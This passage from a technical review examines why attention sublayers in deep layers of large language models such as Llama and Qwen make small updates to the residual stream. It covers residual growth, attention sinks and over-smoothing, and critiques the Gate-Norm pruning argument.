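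When He and colleagues ranked attention and MLP sublayers together, the 14 lowest scores in Mistral-7B and the 18 lowest in Llama-2-13B all belonged to attention sublayers. In both models, about 45% of the attention sublayers therefore change the direction of the residual stream less than any MLP does. This comparison is more informative than a low attention score alone. The stream is just as long for the MLP in the same block, so its length alone cannot explain why attention turns it so much less.

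It is less clear how suddenly attention's contribution falls below the MLP's. Csordás and colleagues contrast the sharp drop in Llama 3.1 70B with an earlier finding by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024). *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* also reports that attention contributes less than the MLP in later layers, but the difference is slight and develops gradually.

Attention and the MLP can also differ in kind. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how each sublayer changes the arrangement of a prompt's token vectors relative to one another. The measure is effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors differ. To calculate it, Eliasof subtracts the mean vector from every token's vector and computes the covariance between every pair of token positions. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th eigenvalue in the total, then

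$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one direction.

Eliasof recorded the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 240 examples from three multiple-choice benchmarks. At the layer where the stream's effective rank was lowest, attention raised it by 5.4% on average (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%) and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Attention raised effective rank and the MLP lowered it in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

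This direction is surprising for attention, because one might expect a weighted average over earlier positions to make token vectors more alike. The result also shows that two updates of similar importance can have opposite effects on the stream, which a norm ratio or cosine importance score would not reveal. However, the measurement is little evidence about deep attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, effective rank is lowest about 11% of the way up, around the fourth of 28 blocks.

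A change in effective rank also doesn't measure how much information moves between positions. On the same examples, Eliasof measured the ratio of the covariance between different answer options to the covariance within each option. Attention lowered this ratio by 4.0% and the MLP raised it by 2.5%. The MLP has no access to other positions, so it must have raised the ratio by transforming each token separately.

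Eliasof does not split changes in later layers by sublayer in the same way, but finds that effective rank falls to a minimum inside the network and then rises toward the end across 14 models from four families. Late layers therefore rearrange the token vectors relative to one another, even in families where each layer's update is small compared with the stream. The main curves sample only five depths, including the final layer, so an unusually large last update could account for part of the rise.

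### The first and last layers

The first layer stands out in every set of measurements that includes it. In LLaMA-13B, the first attention update is about 1.4 times as long as the vector it is added to, roughly three times the ratio in the next few layers. He and colleagues had to plot the first layer of MAP-Neo-7B separately because its importance scores were so much higher than those of the other layers. For similar reasons, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* leaves the first quarter of the layers and the final layer out of its plots.

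At the first layer, the residual stream holds only the token's embedding, so the attention update is large relative to it. This makes the first layer a poor baseline for judging the deep ones. In LLaMA-13B, a deep-layer ratio of $r = 0.08$ is about one-eighteenth of the first layer's ratio, but about a quarter of the ratio in layers 5 to 16.

The last layers are harder to interpret. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, compared the output of each layer of Llama 2 7B and 13B with the output of the layer before. The cosine similarity rises with depth, except at the last layer, where it is lowest. Csordás and colleagues also found that updates grow again in the last layers of the Llama 3.1 models. When He and colleagues describe deep layers as unimportant, they exclude the last ones.

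In LLaMA-13B, by contrast, the attention ratio is lowest in the final layer, at about 0.08. Tyukin and colleagues measured whole layers, so the two results are compatible if the final MLP makes the large change. An attention update with a ratio of 0.08 can turn the stream by no more than 5 degrees. Llama 2 13B has the same number of layers, and if its final attention sublayer behaves similarly, almost all the turning must come from the MLP.

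The averaging method is another possible explanation, because a few very long residual vectors can keep a ratio of summed lengths low even if attention makes large updates for most tokens. Choosing between the two explanations would require measuring both the norm ratio and the cosine importance of the final attention sublayer in the same model.

A large update at either end of the network is also not necessarily the most important. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the length of each attention head's output vector in Qwen3-8B-Base as the model answered GSM8K problems. The heads it classes as composition-oriented lie mostly in the middle layers. It concludes that the strongest transformation of the representation occurs in a limited range of depths, not in the outermost layers. Its criteria differ from the norm ratio, which is one more reason to read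 the ratio only as a measure of size.

### Differences between model families

The Qwen 3 models fit the Llama pattern less well. In the 8B and 14B versions, Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers' contribution remains steadier than in the Llama models, especially in the 14B version. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers and reverses the Llama pattern, with early layers contributing less than late ones.

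Even so, Csordás and colleagues describe the cosine between updates and the residual stream as consistent across all the models they tested, including Qwen 3 32B. Updates can therefore change from erasing to strengthening without getting smaller. The two changes coincide in Llama 3.1 70B, but the Qwen results suggest that they are at least partly separate.

The final conference version of the paper adds OLMo 2, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In this version, Csordás and colleagues report that the upper half of the network adds far less to the residual stream than the lower half in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, with a clear-cut change between the halves. This description fits the Llama models, but not the earlier plots for Qwen 3 32B.

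Models of the same size and design can also differ in which blocks matter most. He et al. ranked the blocks of Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B by importance and got a different removal order for each model. They suspect that differences in training, such as the number of training tokens, are the cause. In both models, though, the deeper attention sublayers would be removed first.

Model families also differ in how the updates of neighboring layers combine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the directions in which different layers write to the residual stream across seven families of open-weight models. In two of the models it shows, adjacent layers tend to write opposing vectors through the first two-thirds of the network. The paper interprets this as one layer correcting the previous one.

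Where updates oppose each other, their individual sizes overstate how far the early layers move the stream in total. The effect may be modest. If two equally long updates have a cosine of −0.2, their sum is about 11% shorter than if they were perpendicular. However, the plots cut values off at −0.2, so the true cosines could be more negative. In these two models, the opposition does not extend to the last third of the layers. The small updates there do not appear to cancel, so they may make up a larger share of the total change than a layer-by-layer plot suggests.

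### Sample sizes and missing variation between tokens

Many of these curves are computed from small amounts of text. The main results from Csordás and colleagues come from ten math problems, a few thousand tokens at most. This may be enough to estimate an average, since He and colleagues' importance scores were already stable with 4 samples, but each of those samples was much longer than a typical GSM8K problem.

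The kind of text tested may matter more than the amount. Math word problems are short, so the relevant numbers are usually only a few sentences back. Attention in deep layers might make larger updates when a model has to retrieve a name from thousands of tokens earlier, but ten GSM8K problems cannot test this. He and colleagues varied the subject matter more widely, but their maps do not separate tokens that need distant information from those that do not.

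The published averages also don't show how the ratio varies between tokens. A deep attention sublayer with an average ratio of 0.08 might add a similar small vector at every token, or it might make essential updates at the few tokens where the model has to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

Saikumar and Varghese used far more text than Csordás and colleagues, but their ratio combines all the tokens into one number per layer. Plotting each layer's ratio at, say, the median token and the 99th percentile would help distinguish the two cases. This would also require plenty of text, because if an attention sublayer makes a large update at only one token in 10,000, a sample of ten word problems will most likely contain no such token.

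## Why deep attention updates are small relative to the residual stream

An attention update can be small relative to the residual stream because the update is short or because the stream is long. Growth of the stream, averaging over many tokens, attention sinks and over-smoothing could all contribute to the decline in the update's relative size with depth. They differ in which length they affect, and over-smoothing can limit token mixing without shortening the update.

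### Residual growth

The residual stream tends to lengthen with depth as sublayers add their outputs to it. Because of pre-norm, the attention sublayers in blocks 2 and 40 receive inputs of about the same size, but the one in block 40 adds its output to a much longer vector. Csordás and colleagues point out that at the start of training, sublayers at every depth add vectors of the same expected length, so later ones change the stream's direction less. Training can offset this by enlarging the later weights, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages such growth by penalizing large weights.

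A simple calculation shows how much decline to expect if training neither mutes nor amplifies deep attention. Suppose that the embedding and every update have length 1 and that all of them are uncorrelated. The stream that enters the attention sublayer of block $l$, counting from 1, is the sum of the embedding, $l-1$ attention updates and $l-1$ MLP updates, which makes $2l-1$ vectors. The squared lengths of uncorrelated vectors add up on average, so the stream has length $\sqrt{2l-1}$ and the attention-to-input norm ratio is

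$$r_l = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2l-1}}$$

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why later layers need larger outputs. After $L$ independent contributions of length 1, a layer has to write a vector about $\sqrt{L}$ long to overwrite their sum. In block 40, that length would be 9.

The table compares this baseline with the ratios that Saikumar and Varghese measured in LLaMA-13B.

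| Attention sublayer | Baseline $r$ | Measured $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | about 1.4 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.58 to 0.38 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 5 to 16 | 0.33 to 0.18 | about 0.3 |
| 23 to 40 | 0.15 to 0.11 | below 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.11 | about 0.08 |

The baseline falls to 0.15 at block 22, so a ratio of that size is not evidence that attention has learned to write smaller updates. Small changes to the assumptions produce the lower value at block 40, so it needs no special explanation either. If MLP updates are twice as long as attention updates, the baseline at block 40 drops to 0.07. If all updates keep the same length but have a cosine of 0.1 with the stream from block 20 onward, it drops to 0.08. Csordás and colleagues found a shift toward positive cosines near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, but nobody has shown that LLaMA-13B has a shift of this size.

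The baseline predicts the shape of the curve much less accurately. The measured ratio stays near 0.3 up to block 16 and has at least halved by block 23, while the baseline stream lengthens by only 20% between those blocks. Either the attention updates get shorter there in absolute terms, as the hypothesis that training mutes deep attention predicts, or the stream grows much faster than it would with uncorrelated updates of equal length.

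Trained models can also compensate for residual growth by producing larger updates. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-block model that OpenAI released in 2019, residual vectors at token positions after the first lengthen by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41, which makes them almost five times as long. Updates must grow with the stream to sustain this rate, because a block's combined update must be at least 4.5% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, or 30% as long if the update is perpendicular. Until about block 30, the attention updates grow in proportion to the stream, and the weights that produce them grow at a similar rate. After that, the attention updates become smaller relative to the stream.

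Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame residual growth for the weakness of deep layers in general. They study the variance $\sigma^2$ of the stream's entries, which is proportional to its squared length if the entries average zero. Assuming that the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, they derive

$$\sigma_l^2 = \sigma_1^2\,\Theta\left(\prod_{k=1}^{l-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right)\right)$$

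where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". Their abstract describes the growth as exponential, but the derivation gives exponential growth only as an upper limit and linear growth as a lower one. If the formula held exactly, each block would add $\sigma_k$ to the variance, and the variance would grow roughly with the square of depth. This is also the fastest growth that updates of fixed length can produce, since at best they all point the same way and the stream lengthens by a constant amount per update. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth in variance for pre-norm models, which matches the $\sqrt{2l-1}$ baseline.

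Sun and colleagues argue from the growth in variance that deep layers come close to doing nothing. A sublayer turns $x$ into $x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, whose derivative with respect to $x$ is the identity plus a term that normalization divides by $\sigma$, so this term shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. They plot these derivatives for Llama-2-7B, averaged over tokens, and the off-diagonal entries shrink with depth. But a derivative near the identity does not imply a small update. A sublayer that adds the same vector $b$ to every input has the identity as its exact derivative, however large $b$ is. The derivative measures how much the output responds to a small change in the stream, and when the stream's norm is large, a change of fixed size makes little difference after normalization.

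Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalization was applied. In the pre-norm model, the deep layers were highly similar, and removing one reduced performance only slightly. In the model that normalized after each addition, the early layers were similar, while the deep ones were more distinct and more important. This is good evidence that pre-norm causes much of the decline, but it concerns whole layers of very small models. The two designs also differ in how gradients change as they pass back through the network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the residual stream's length.

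*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of equal width and increasing depth. It found that deeper models had higher variance in the last layer and less effective layers, though they also had more parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested Sun and colleagues' proposed remedy, which slows variance growth, and found no improvement in the use of deep layers on three diagnostics. Variance growth is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

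If residual growth explains the small updates, they are small only relative to the residual stream. The attention sublayer still writes a vector of the usual length, which can contain information from other tokens, although later sublayers read it at a smaller scale.

### Averaging over many tokens

Averaging, by contrast, shortens the update itself. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and vectors that point in different directions partly cancel in an average. Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens whose value vectors all have length $v$ and are uncorrelated. The squared length of the output is then

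$$\|o\|^2 = n\left(\frac{v}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{n}$$

so the output is shorter than a single value vector by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. It is a tenth as long for 100 tokens and about 3% as long for 1,000. With unequal weights, $1/\sum_j \alpha_j^2$ takes the place of $n$. A head that puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest thinly over many others averages over about four tokens by this measure, and its output is half as long as a value vector.

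Cancellation is weaker if the value vectors resemble one another. If their average pairwise cosine is $\rho$, the formula for even attention becomes

$$\frac{\|o\|}{v} = \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, the output stays at least half as long as a value vector no matter how many tokens the head averages.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of averaging in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. They fed the model random tokens and measured how much each dimension of the averaged values varied between sequences. The variation was greatest at the first position, which can attend only to itself, and fell sharply over the following positions. This measure excludes any component that all the value vectors share, so the full length of the output may not fall as steeply.

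Averaging is a poor explanation for the decline with depth, however, because attention tends to be most diffuse in early layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured how evenly heads spread their attention in several models. Attention was broad in roughly the first fifth of the network or less, then narrowed abruptly. Averaging should therefore shorten the early updates most, yet these are the largest relative to the residual stream, so the stream's small norm in early layers must outweigh the effect of averaging.

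An experiment on LLaMA3.1-8B suggests that deep attention updates are short in absolute terms. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) replaced attention in the top eight layers with a simpler operation in which each token reads only its own value vector. They then searched for the scale factor in each layer that gave the lowest perplexity. From the top layer down, the best factors on WikiText were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. The factors of 0.2 or less below the top layer are what one would expect if the original heads wrote vectors much shorter than a token's own value vector. But a factor near zero would also be best if a token's own value vector pointed in an unhelpful direction.

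### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add cannot give every token a weight of zero. It can get nearly the same result with an attention sink, a token that receives most of the weight but has a very short value vector. If a head puts 95% of its weight on a sink whose value vector is 2% as long as the others, its output is at most about 7% as long as an ordinary value vector. The update is therefore small in absolute terms, regardless of the length of the residual stream vector.

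Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head writes a substantial update after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

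A head could in principle also switch itself off by averaging values that cancel out, or by attending to its own token and giving that token a value of zero. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither works for a single head that must also copy information from earlier tokens, because a later token may need to copy the values that the head would have to cancel or set to zero. The proof assumes a sink with a value of exactly zero and some geometric conditions on the token vectors, mainly that they all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Súkeník and colleagues found that the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B meet this last condition.

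According to Barbero and colleagues, large models need attention sinks to avoid over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the tokens' representations too similar. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further after they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, and the attention patterns became smoother. Removing that token may also disturb the model because the input is then unfamiliar. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of the heads form strong sinks.

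Averaging may explain why the sink is usually the first token. According to Li and colleagues, the first token's attention output stands out because it is the only one not averaged over several tokens. A few neurons with unusually large weights in an early MLP respond to it and make the first token's residual vector extremely long, and heads in later layers then attend strongly to that token. When Li and colleagues prevented the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink too. Amplifying how far its attention output deviated from the mean had the same effect, but simply lengthening the output did not. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the MLP's role in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's update to the first token, after which that token's vector stayed close to normal length and the sinks disappeared.

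A head's output depends on the values as well as the attention weights, so an attention sink does not prove that the update is small. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding heads that contribute nothing. They set the outputs of suspected heads to zero in 14 models while each model answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could switch off an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they used the best of their other scores for each model, usually one based on the length of the head's output vector, they could switch off an average of 12.2%.

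These inactive heads do not explain why deep attention updates are small. Even 12.2% is a small share of all heads. In addition, the most successful score compares each head with its layer's average, so it would miss a deep layer in which all the heads have equally small outputs.

Some attention sinks produce full-sized updates. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish null sinks, whose value vectors are near zero, from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary length and which write nearly the same vector to every token. They found both in DINOv2, a family of image models. The null sinks, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the broadcast sinks were in deeper layers. Replacing a null sink's value vector with zero barely affected the final representations, but replacing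 it with an ordinary one disrupted them.

In image models, every position can attend to every other, so a broadcast sink can collect information from the whole image and send it out again. The first token of a decoder-only model cannot do this because it can attend only to itself. If that token is a fixed marker, its value vector is the same for every text, so a head that attends only to it moves no information about the text, however large the head's update is. The amount of attention on a first-token sink is therefore better evidence of how much the head mixes information between tokens than of how large its update is.

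Sinks also appear too early to explain the drop in LLaMA-13B by themselves. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply at about layer 2. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the sink phase between about 20% and 85% of the way up the network, after which attention becomes more local. But the ratio in LLaMA-13B stays at about 0.3 until 40% of the way up and is lowest in the final layer. Sinks may keep the updates small throughout this range, but they would have to become stronger or more numerous near the middle to produce the drop.

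The sink token's long residual vector can also lower Saikumar and Varghese's ratio of summed lengths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's vector grows a thousandfold or more in length in several models. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one such vector could halve the ratio.

### Over-smoothing and rank collapse

Attention has little distinct information to move if the token vectors in a text have become nearly identical, a condition called over-smoothing. In its extreme form, rank collapse, all the token vectors approach their average, and their matrix approaches rank one. Repeated attention causes rank collapse in simplified networks with no residual connections or MLPs. Barbero and colleagues distinguish rank collapse, which develops with depth, from representational collapse, in which the last two tokens become indistinguishable as the text gets longer.

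Liu and Liu use over-smoothing to explain why deep attention matters less. When the token vectors in a layer are nearly parallel, their keys are nearly the same after normalization. Every query then gives almost the same score to all positions, so the softmax weights are nearly even and the head averages the tokens instead of selecting particular ones. This result holds exactly only in the limit where tokens become parallel, and real heads can still magnify small differences between keys. Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so even identical tokens can receive different scores at different distances.

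The weights hardly matter once the values are the same, however. If every value vector equals $v$, the head's output at any position is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v = v$$

because the weights add up to one. The head writes the same vector everywhere and moves no information that distinguishes one token from another, but its output is as long as a full value vector. Over-smoothing therefore predicts little useful mixing without predicting a small update, either in absolute terms or relative to the stream. It even counteracts the shortening that averaging causes, since the ratio $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$ approaches 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

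This case also contradicts part of Liu and Liu's analysis. They state that averaging preserves the overall length of the token vectors only if each position copies a single token. But when the token vectors are identical, any weighted average of them also has the same length. This exception matters here because they believe deep layers approach that condition.

Whether attention in trained models makes tokens more alike depends on what the heads write as well as where they attend. Súkeník and colleagues compare a head that attends only to its own token with one that attends evenly to all earlier tokens. If the value and output matrices tend to reinforce what distinguishes a token from the average, attending to other tokens weakens the reinforcement, and the tokens become more similar. If the matrices strongly erase what distinguishes a token, attending to other tokens weakens the erasure,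 and the tokens become less similar. About half the heads in the models they tested meet the first condition, and few meet the second.

Súkeník and colleagues found that an average head's attention pattern in LLaMA3-8B made tokens slightly more similar, after they rescaled the head's output to the length of the original vectors. Replacing the pattern with even attention made the tokens considerably more similar. Trained attention patterns thus limit over-smoothing, and sinks are one reason. A head that uses a sink avoids the mixing that would make tokens alike, so it is difficult to explain the same small updates by both sinks and severe over-smoothing.

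Low-rank representations in the middle layers are not necessarily a sign of over-smoothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in a text's token vectors lies along one direction in these layers. They proved that a single very long vector is enough to cause this, and found that the first token's vector accounts for most of the effect, so the remaining tokens could still differ greatly from one another. Eliasof found that effective rank rises in the late layers, which does not suggest a steady collapse with depth either.

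Heads can also prevent over-smoothing by having each token attend to itself, which Súkeník and colleagues call diagonal attention. They found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 40% of their attention on the current token. Sinks are probably more common because they often require smaller weights. The norm ratio would include a diagonal head's full update, even though the head moves no information between tokens.

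## The attention suppression hypothesis and its test from query and key weights

Saikumar and Varghese propose a single cause for the small updates in deep layers, which they call the attention suppression hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis states that deep attention sublayers learn during pretraining to suppress their own output, so the residual stream reaches the MLP almost unchanged. The upper part of the network would then rely entirely on the residual path and the MLPs.

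The hypothesis is that the updates are small and that training made them smaller. Saikumar and Varghese offer low cosine importance and a falling norm ratio as direct support, but both measurements come from finished models, so they can't show whether training shrank the updates. The hypothesis also predicts, more unusually, that a suppressed sublayer leaves a recognizable pattern in its query and key weights. If so, researchers could find such sublayers without running the model on any text.

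### The Gate-Norm argument

Saikumar and Varghese turn this prediction into a score called Gate-Norm. For each attention sublayer, they join the query matrices of all heads into one matrix $W_q$ and the key matrices into another, $W_k$, and compute

$$M = W_q W_k^\top, \qquad m = \|M\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The norm of the product $M$ is a better choice than the separate norms of the query and key weight matrices, because doubling every query and halving every key changes both separate norms but leaves $M$ and the attention weights unchanged. The method then removes the sublayers with the smallest $m$. Scoring a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters takes about 0.3 seconds on a GPU.

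The argument from a small $m$ to a low cosine importance starts with the attention scores. Let $z_i$ be the normalized vector at position $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens. Saikumar and Varghese write the score between two positions as

$$L_{ij} = \frac{z_i^\top M z_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad |L_{ij}| \le C m$$

where $C$ is a constant that they take to be of order 1. If $m$ is far below 1, every score is close to zero, and the softmax gives every position nearly the same weight, $1/n$. The attention update at position $i$ then splits into two parts:

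$$u_i = s + \Delta_i, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} W_o v_j$$

The vector $s$ is the unweighted average of the values after the output projection $W_o$, and it is the same for every token. The remainder $\Delta_i$ differs between tokens, and its length is at most proportional to $m$.

To remove $s$, Saikumar and Varghese mean-centre the residual vectors, subtracting the average over all tokens from each vector both before and after the update. The centred vectors differ only by the small remainder, so their cosine importance is at most proportional to $m$. They then add the shared shift back and conclude that the importance of the original vectors is also at most proportional to $m$.

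One gap in the proof is easy to repair. The proof bounds each weight's deviation from $1/n$ only by a multiple of $m$, so its bound on the sum of all $n$ deviations grows in proportion to $n$. But when the scores are small, each deviation is roughly a score divided by $n$, so the total stays proportional to $m$.

### The average that remains

The last step fails because averaging does not shrink errors that all have the same sign and size. Saikumar and Varghese accept that putting $s$ back may change each token's cosine by up to $\|s\|/\|x\|$, a bound that does not depend on $m$, but they state that averaging over $T$ tokens reduces this error to the order of $1/T$. Suppose every residual vector has length 100, and $s$ has length 30 and is perpendicular to all of them. With $m = 0$, the centred importance is zero, but the actual importance is 0.042 for a text of any length.

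The derivation therefore shows that weak coupling between queries and keys leaves little token-specific update, but not that the whole update is small. The shared shift is small if the value vectors are short or cancel out, and it is small relative to the residual stream if the residual stream has a large norm, but $M$ contains no information about the values or the residual stream's norm.

Attention spread evenly across tokens still moves information between them. Every position receives the average of the text's value vectors, which may encode its language, its topic or whether a certain word has occurred. Súkeník and colleagues found that denser attention patterns typically make the token vectors in trained models more alike, rather than leaving them unchanged. The main exception was GPT-2 XL on computer code, where exactly even attention made token vectors less alike than many heads'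 learned patterns did, although those patterns were already close to even.

Causal attention causes a further problem, because the shift is no longer shared. A token at position $i$ can only average the first $i$ values, so with $m = 0$ its update is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} W_o v_j$$

The first token receives its own value in full, the second receives the average of the first two values, and so on. If the projected values are uncorrelated and have length 1, the mean squared length of these updates over a text of $T$ tokens is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T)/T$, which is 0.18 for 20 tokens and 0.004 for 2,048. Mean-centring removes about half of this for 20 tokens and about a quarter for 2,048. Even the centred importance therefore doesn't fall to zero with $m$, and the discrepancy is largest for short texts such as benchmark questions.

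### What $m$ leaves out

In practice, the constant $C$ is much larger than 1. In a sublayer as wide as GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 64 per head, each $z_i$ has length $\sqrt{768}$ if the learned scale factors of the normalization are all 1, so $C$ is $768/\sqrt{64} = 96$. If the sublayer is untrained and has random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, $m$ is about 8.5 and the bound allows scores of about 800. But a typical score in one head is only about 0.3, so attention is nearly even although $m$ is well above 1.

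An $M$ with a small norm can also produce sharply concentrated attention. To put 95% of its weight on the first of 1,000 tokens, a head must score that token about 10 higher than the rest. In the same sublayer, an $M$ with a norm of 0.4 can produce this gap if it acts along a single pair of directions and the relevant token vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with them. The size of the scores therefore depends on how $M$ lines up with the token vectors as well as on its norm. Gate-Norm can still work as a ranking if this alignment is similar across the sublayers of a trained model, but the bound does not imply that it is.

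Those scale factors also differ between layers. If one layer's factors are half as large as another's, the same $M$ produces scores a quarter as large. Multiplying the factors into the weights before computing $m$ would correct for this without any text.

Combining all heads in one matrix is harder to justify. $M$ is the sum of one matrix $M_h$ per head, but each head computes its attention weights from its own $M_h$ alone. Two heads with opposite matrices would cancel in the sum, even if both attended very selectively. Less extreme cases also distort the ranking. If the heads' matrices are uncorrelated, their squared norms add up. A sublayer with 39 heads of norm 1 and one of norm 6 then has $m = 8.7$, while a sublayer with 40 heads of norm 1.5 has $m = 9.5$. Gate-Norm removes the sublayer with the strong head first because its $m$ is lower.

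Llama models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. For tokens that are $t$ positions apart, the matrix for a head is

$$M_h(t) = W_{q,h}\, R(t)\, W_{k,h}^\top$$

where $R(t)$ rotates pairs of dimensions at different speeds. Gate-Norm uses $M$ at $t = 0$, which describes only a token's attention to itself. Suppose a head uses a single pair of dimensions, with queries varying only along the first and keys only along the second. Its matrix is zero at $t = 0$. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so for the previous token the coupling is already at 84% of its maximum, the sine of one radian. Such a head would add nothing to $m$, yet it could distinguish the previous token from the current one.

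The most important omission is the value path. If a sublayer's output projection is zero, its update is zero whatever its queries and keys are. Training can suppress a sublayer most directly by shrinking the value or output matrix, which does not affect $M$. A weight-only test of suppression would therefore start with the product of the value and output matrices.

Attention sinks also mute a head, and they do so without weak query-key coupling, since the head must score the sink far above the other tokens. If large query and key weights produce those scores, Gate-Norm rates the sublayer as important and keeps it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, based on attention maps, that most heads in Gemma-3-4B attend mainly to the beginning-of-sequence token or to the current token. Heads that spread their attention evenly occur mostly in low layers, such as layer 2. If the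 deep layers of Llama models are similar, the Gate-Norm derivation does not explain why their updates are small.

### How closely Gate-Norm matches cosine importance

Despite these gaps, removing the sublayers with the lowest $m$ does about as little damage as removing those with the lowest cosine importance. Saikumar and Varghese attribute this to the two measures selecting mostly the same sublayers. When they removed 16 of 40 attention sublayers, the two selections shared 12 in LLaMA-13B and 14 in Llama-2-13B.

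These numbers are less impressive given that both methods select deep layers. In LLaMA-13B, cosine importance selects layers 25 to 40, and Gate-Norm selects 16 layers from about layer 20 upward. A random choice of 16 layers from 20 to 40 would share about 12 with the cosine selection, as Gate-Norm does. In Llama-2-13B, cosine importance selects layers 24 to 39, and Gate-Norm's selection begins at about layer 23. Any 16 of the 18 layers from 23 to 40 must include at least 14 of the cosine selection. Removing the last 16 attention sublayers would match the cosine selection better than Gate-Norm does, sharing 16 layers with it in LLaMA-13B and 15 in Llama-2-13B.

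The overlap is thus good evidence that $m$ tends to be lower in the upper half of these models, but no evidence that $m$ identifies the least active sublayers within that half. Small updates may also cause the lower $m$ rather than result from it. If a deep sublayer has little influence on the prediction, its queries and keys receive a weak training signal, and weight decay can then shrink them. Gate-Norm would still select sublayers in the right part of the network, even if attention there were far from uniform.

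A direct test would replace the learned attention weights in low-$m$ sublayers with exactly equal ones and keep the values. If the Gate-Norm argument is right, the updates should hardly change. Deleting the values as well would then show whether their average matters. The replacement that Liu and Liu tried in high layers does not test the argument, because it discards the average that equal weights would produce.

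### Evidence from training checkpoints

If deep attention sublayers learn to suppress their own output, their updates should shrink at some point during training. He and colleagues computed importance scores for MAP-Neo-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, after every 500 billion training tokens, up to 4.5 trillion. Attention scored lower than the MLPs at every checkpoint. The MLP scores rose gradually, while the attention scores changed much more slowly. He and colleagues conclude that the redundancy comes from inherent properties of attention layers.

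This result counts against gradual muting later in training, but it provides little evidence about early training because the first checkpoint comes after 500 billion tokens. In *Value Residual Learning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 468-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, and the first token in a sequence already attracted a great deal of attention and had short value vectors. A larger model may develop at a different pace, but any muting by attention sinks in MAP-Neo-7B could have been complete long before the first checkpoint.

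The rising MLP scores also make the unchanged attention scores ambiguous. Cosine importance measures an update relative to the residual stream, so if larger MLP updates lengthen the stream during training, attention updates must grow to keep the same score. A study of muting across checkpoints would need to measure the absolute lengths of attention updates.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the query, key, value and output weights of a 12-layer model from early in training. Until about step 4,000, the weight statistics were nearly identical across layers because all layers had the same initialization. The norms separated only later, so any difference in $m$ between deep and shallow layers must come from training. Small updates need not come from training, however, because residual growth lowers the norm ratio even when every layer has the same weight statistics.

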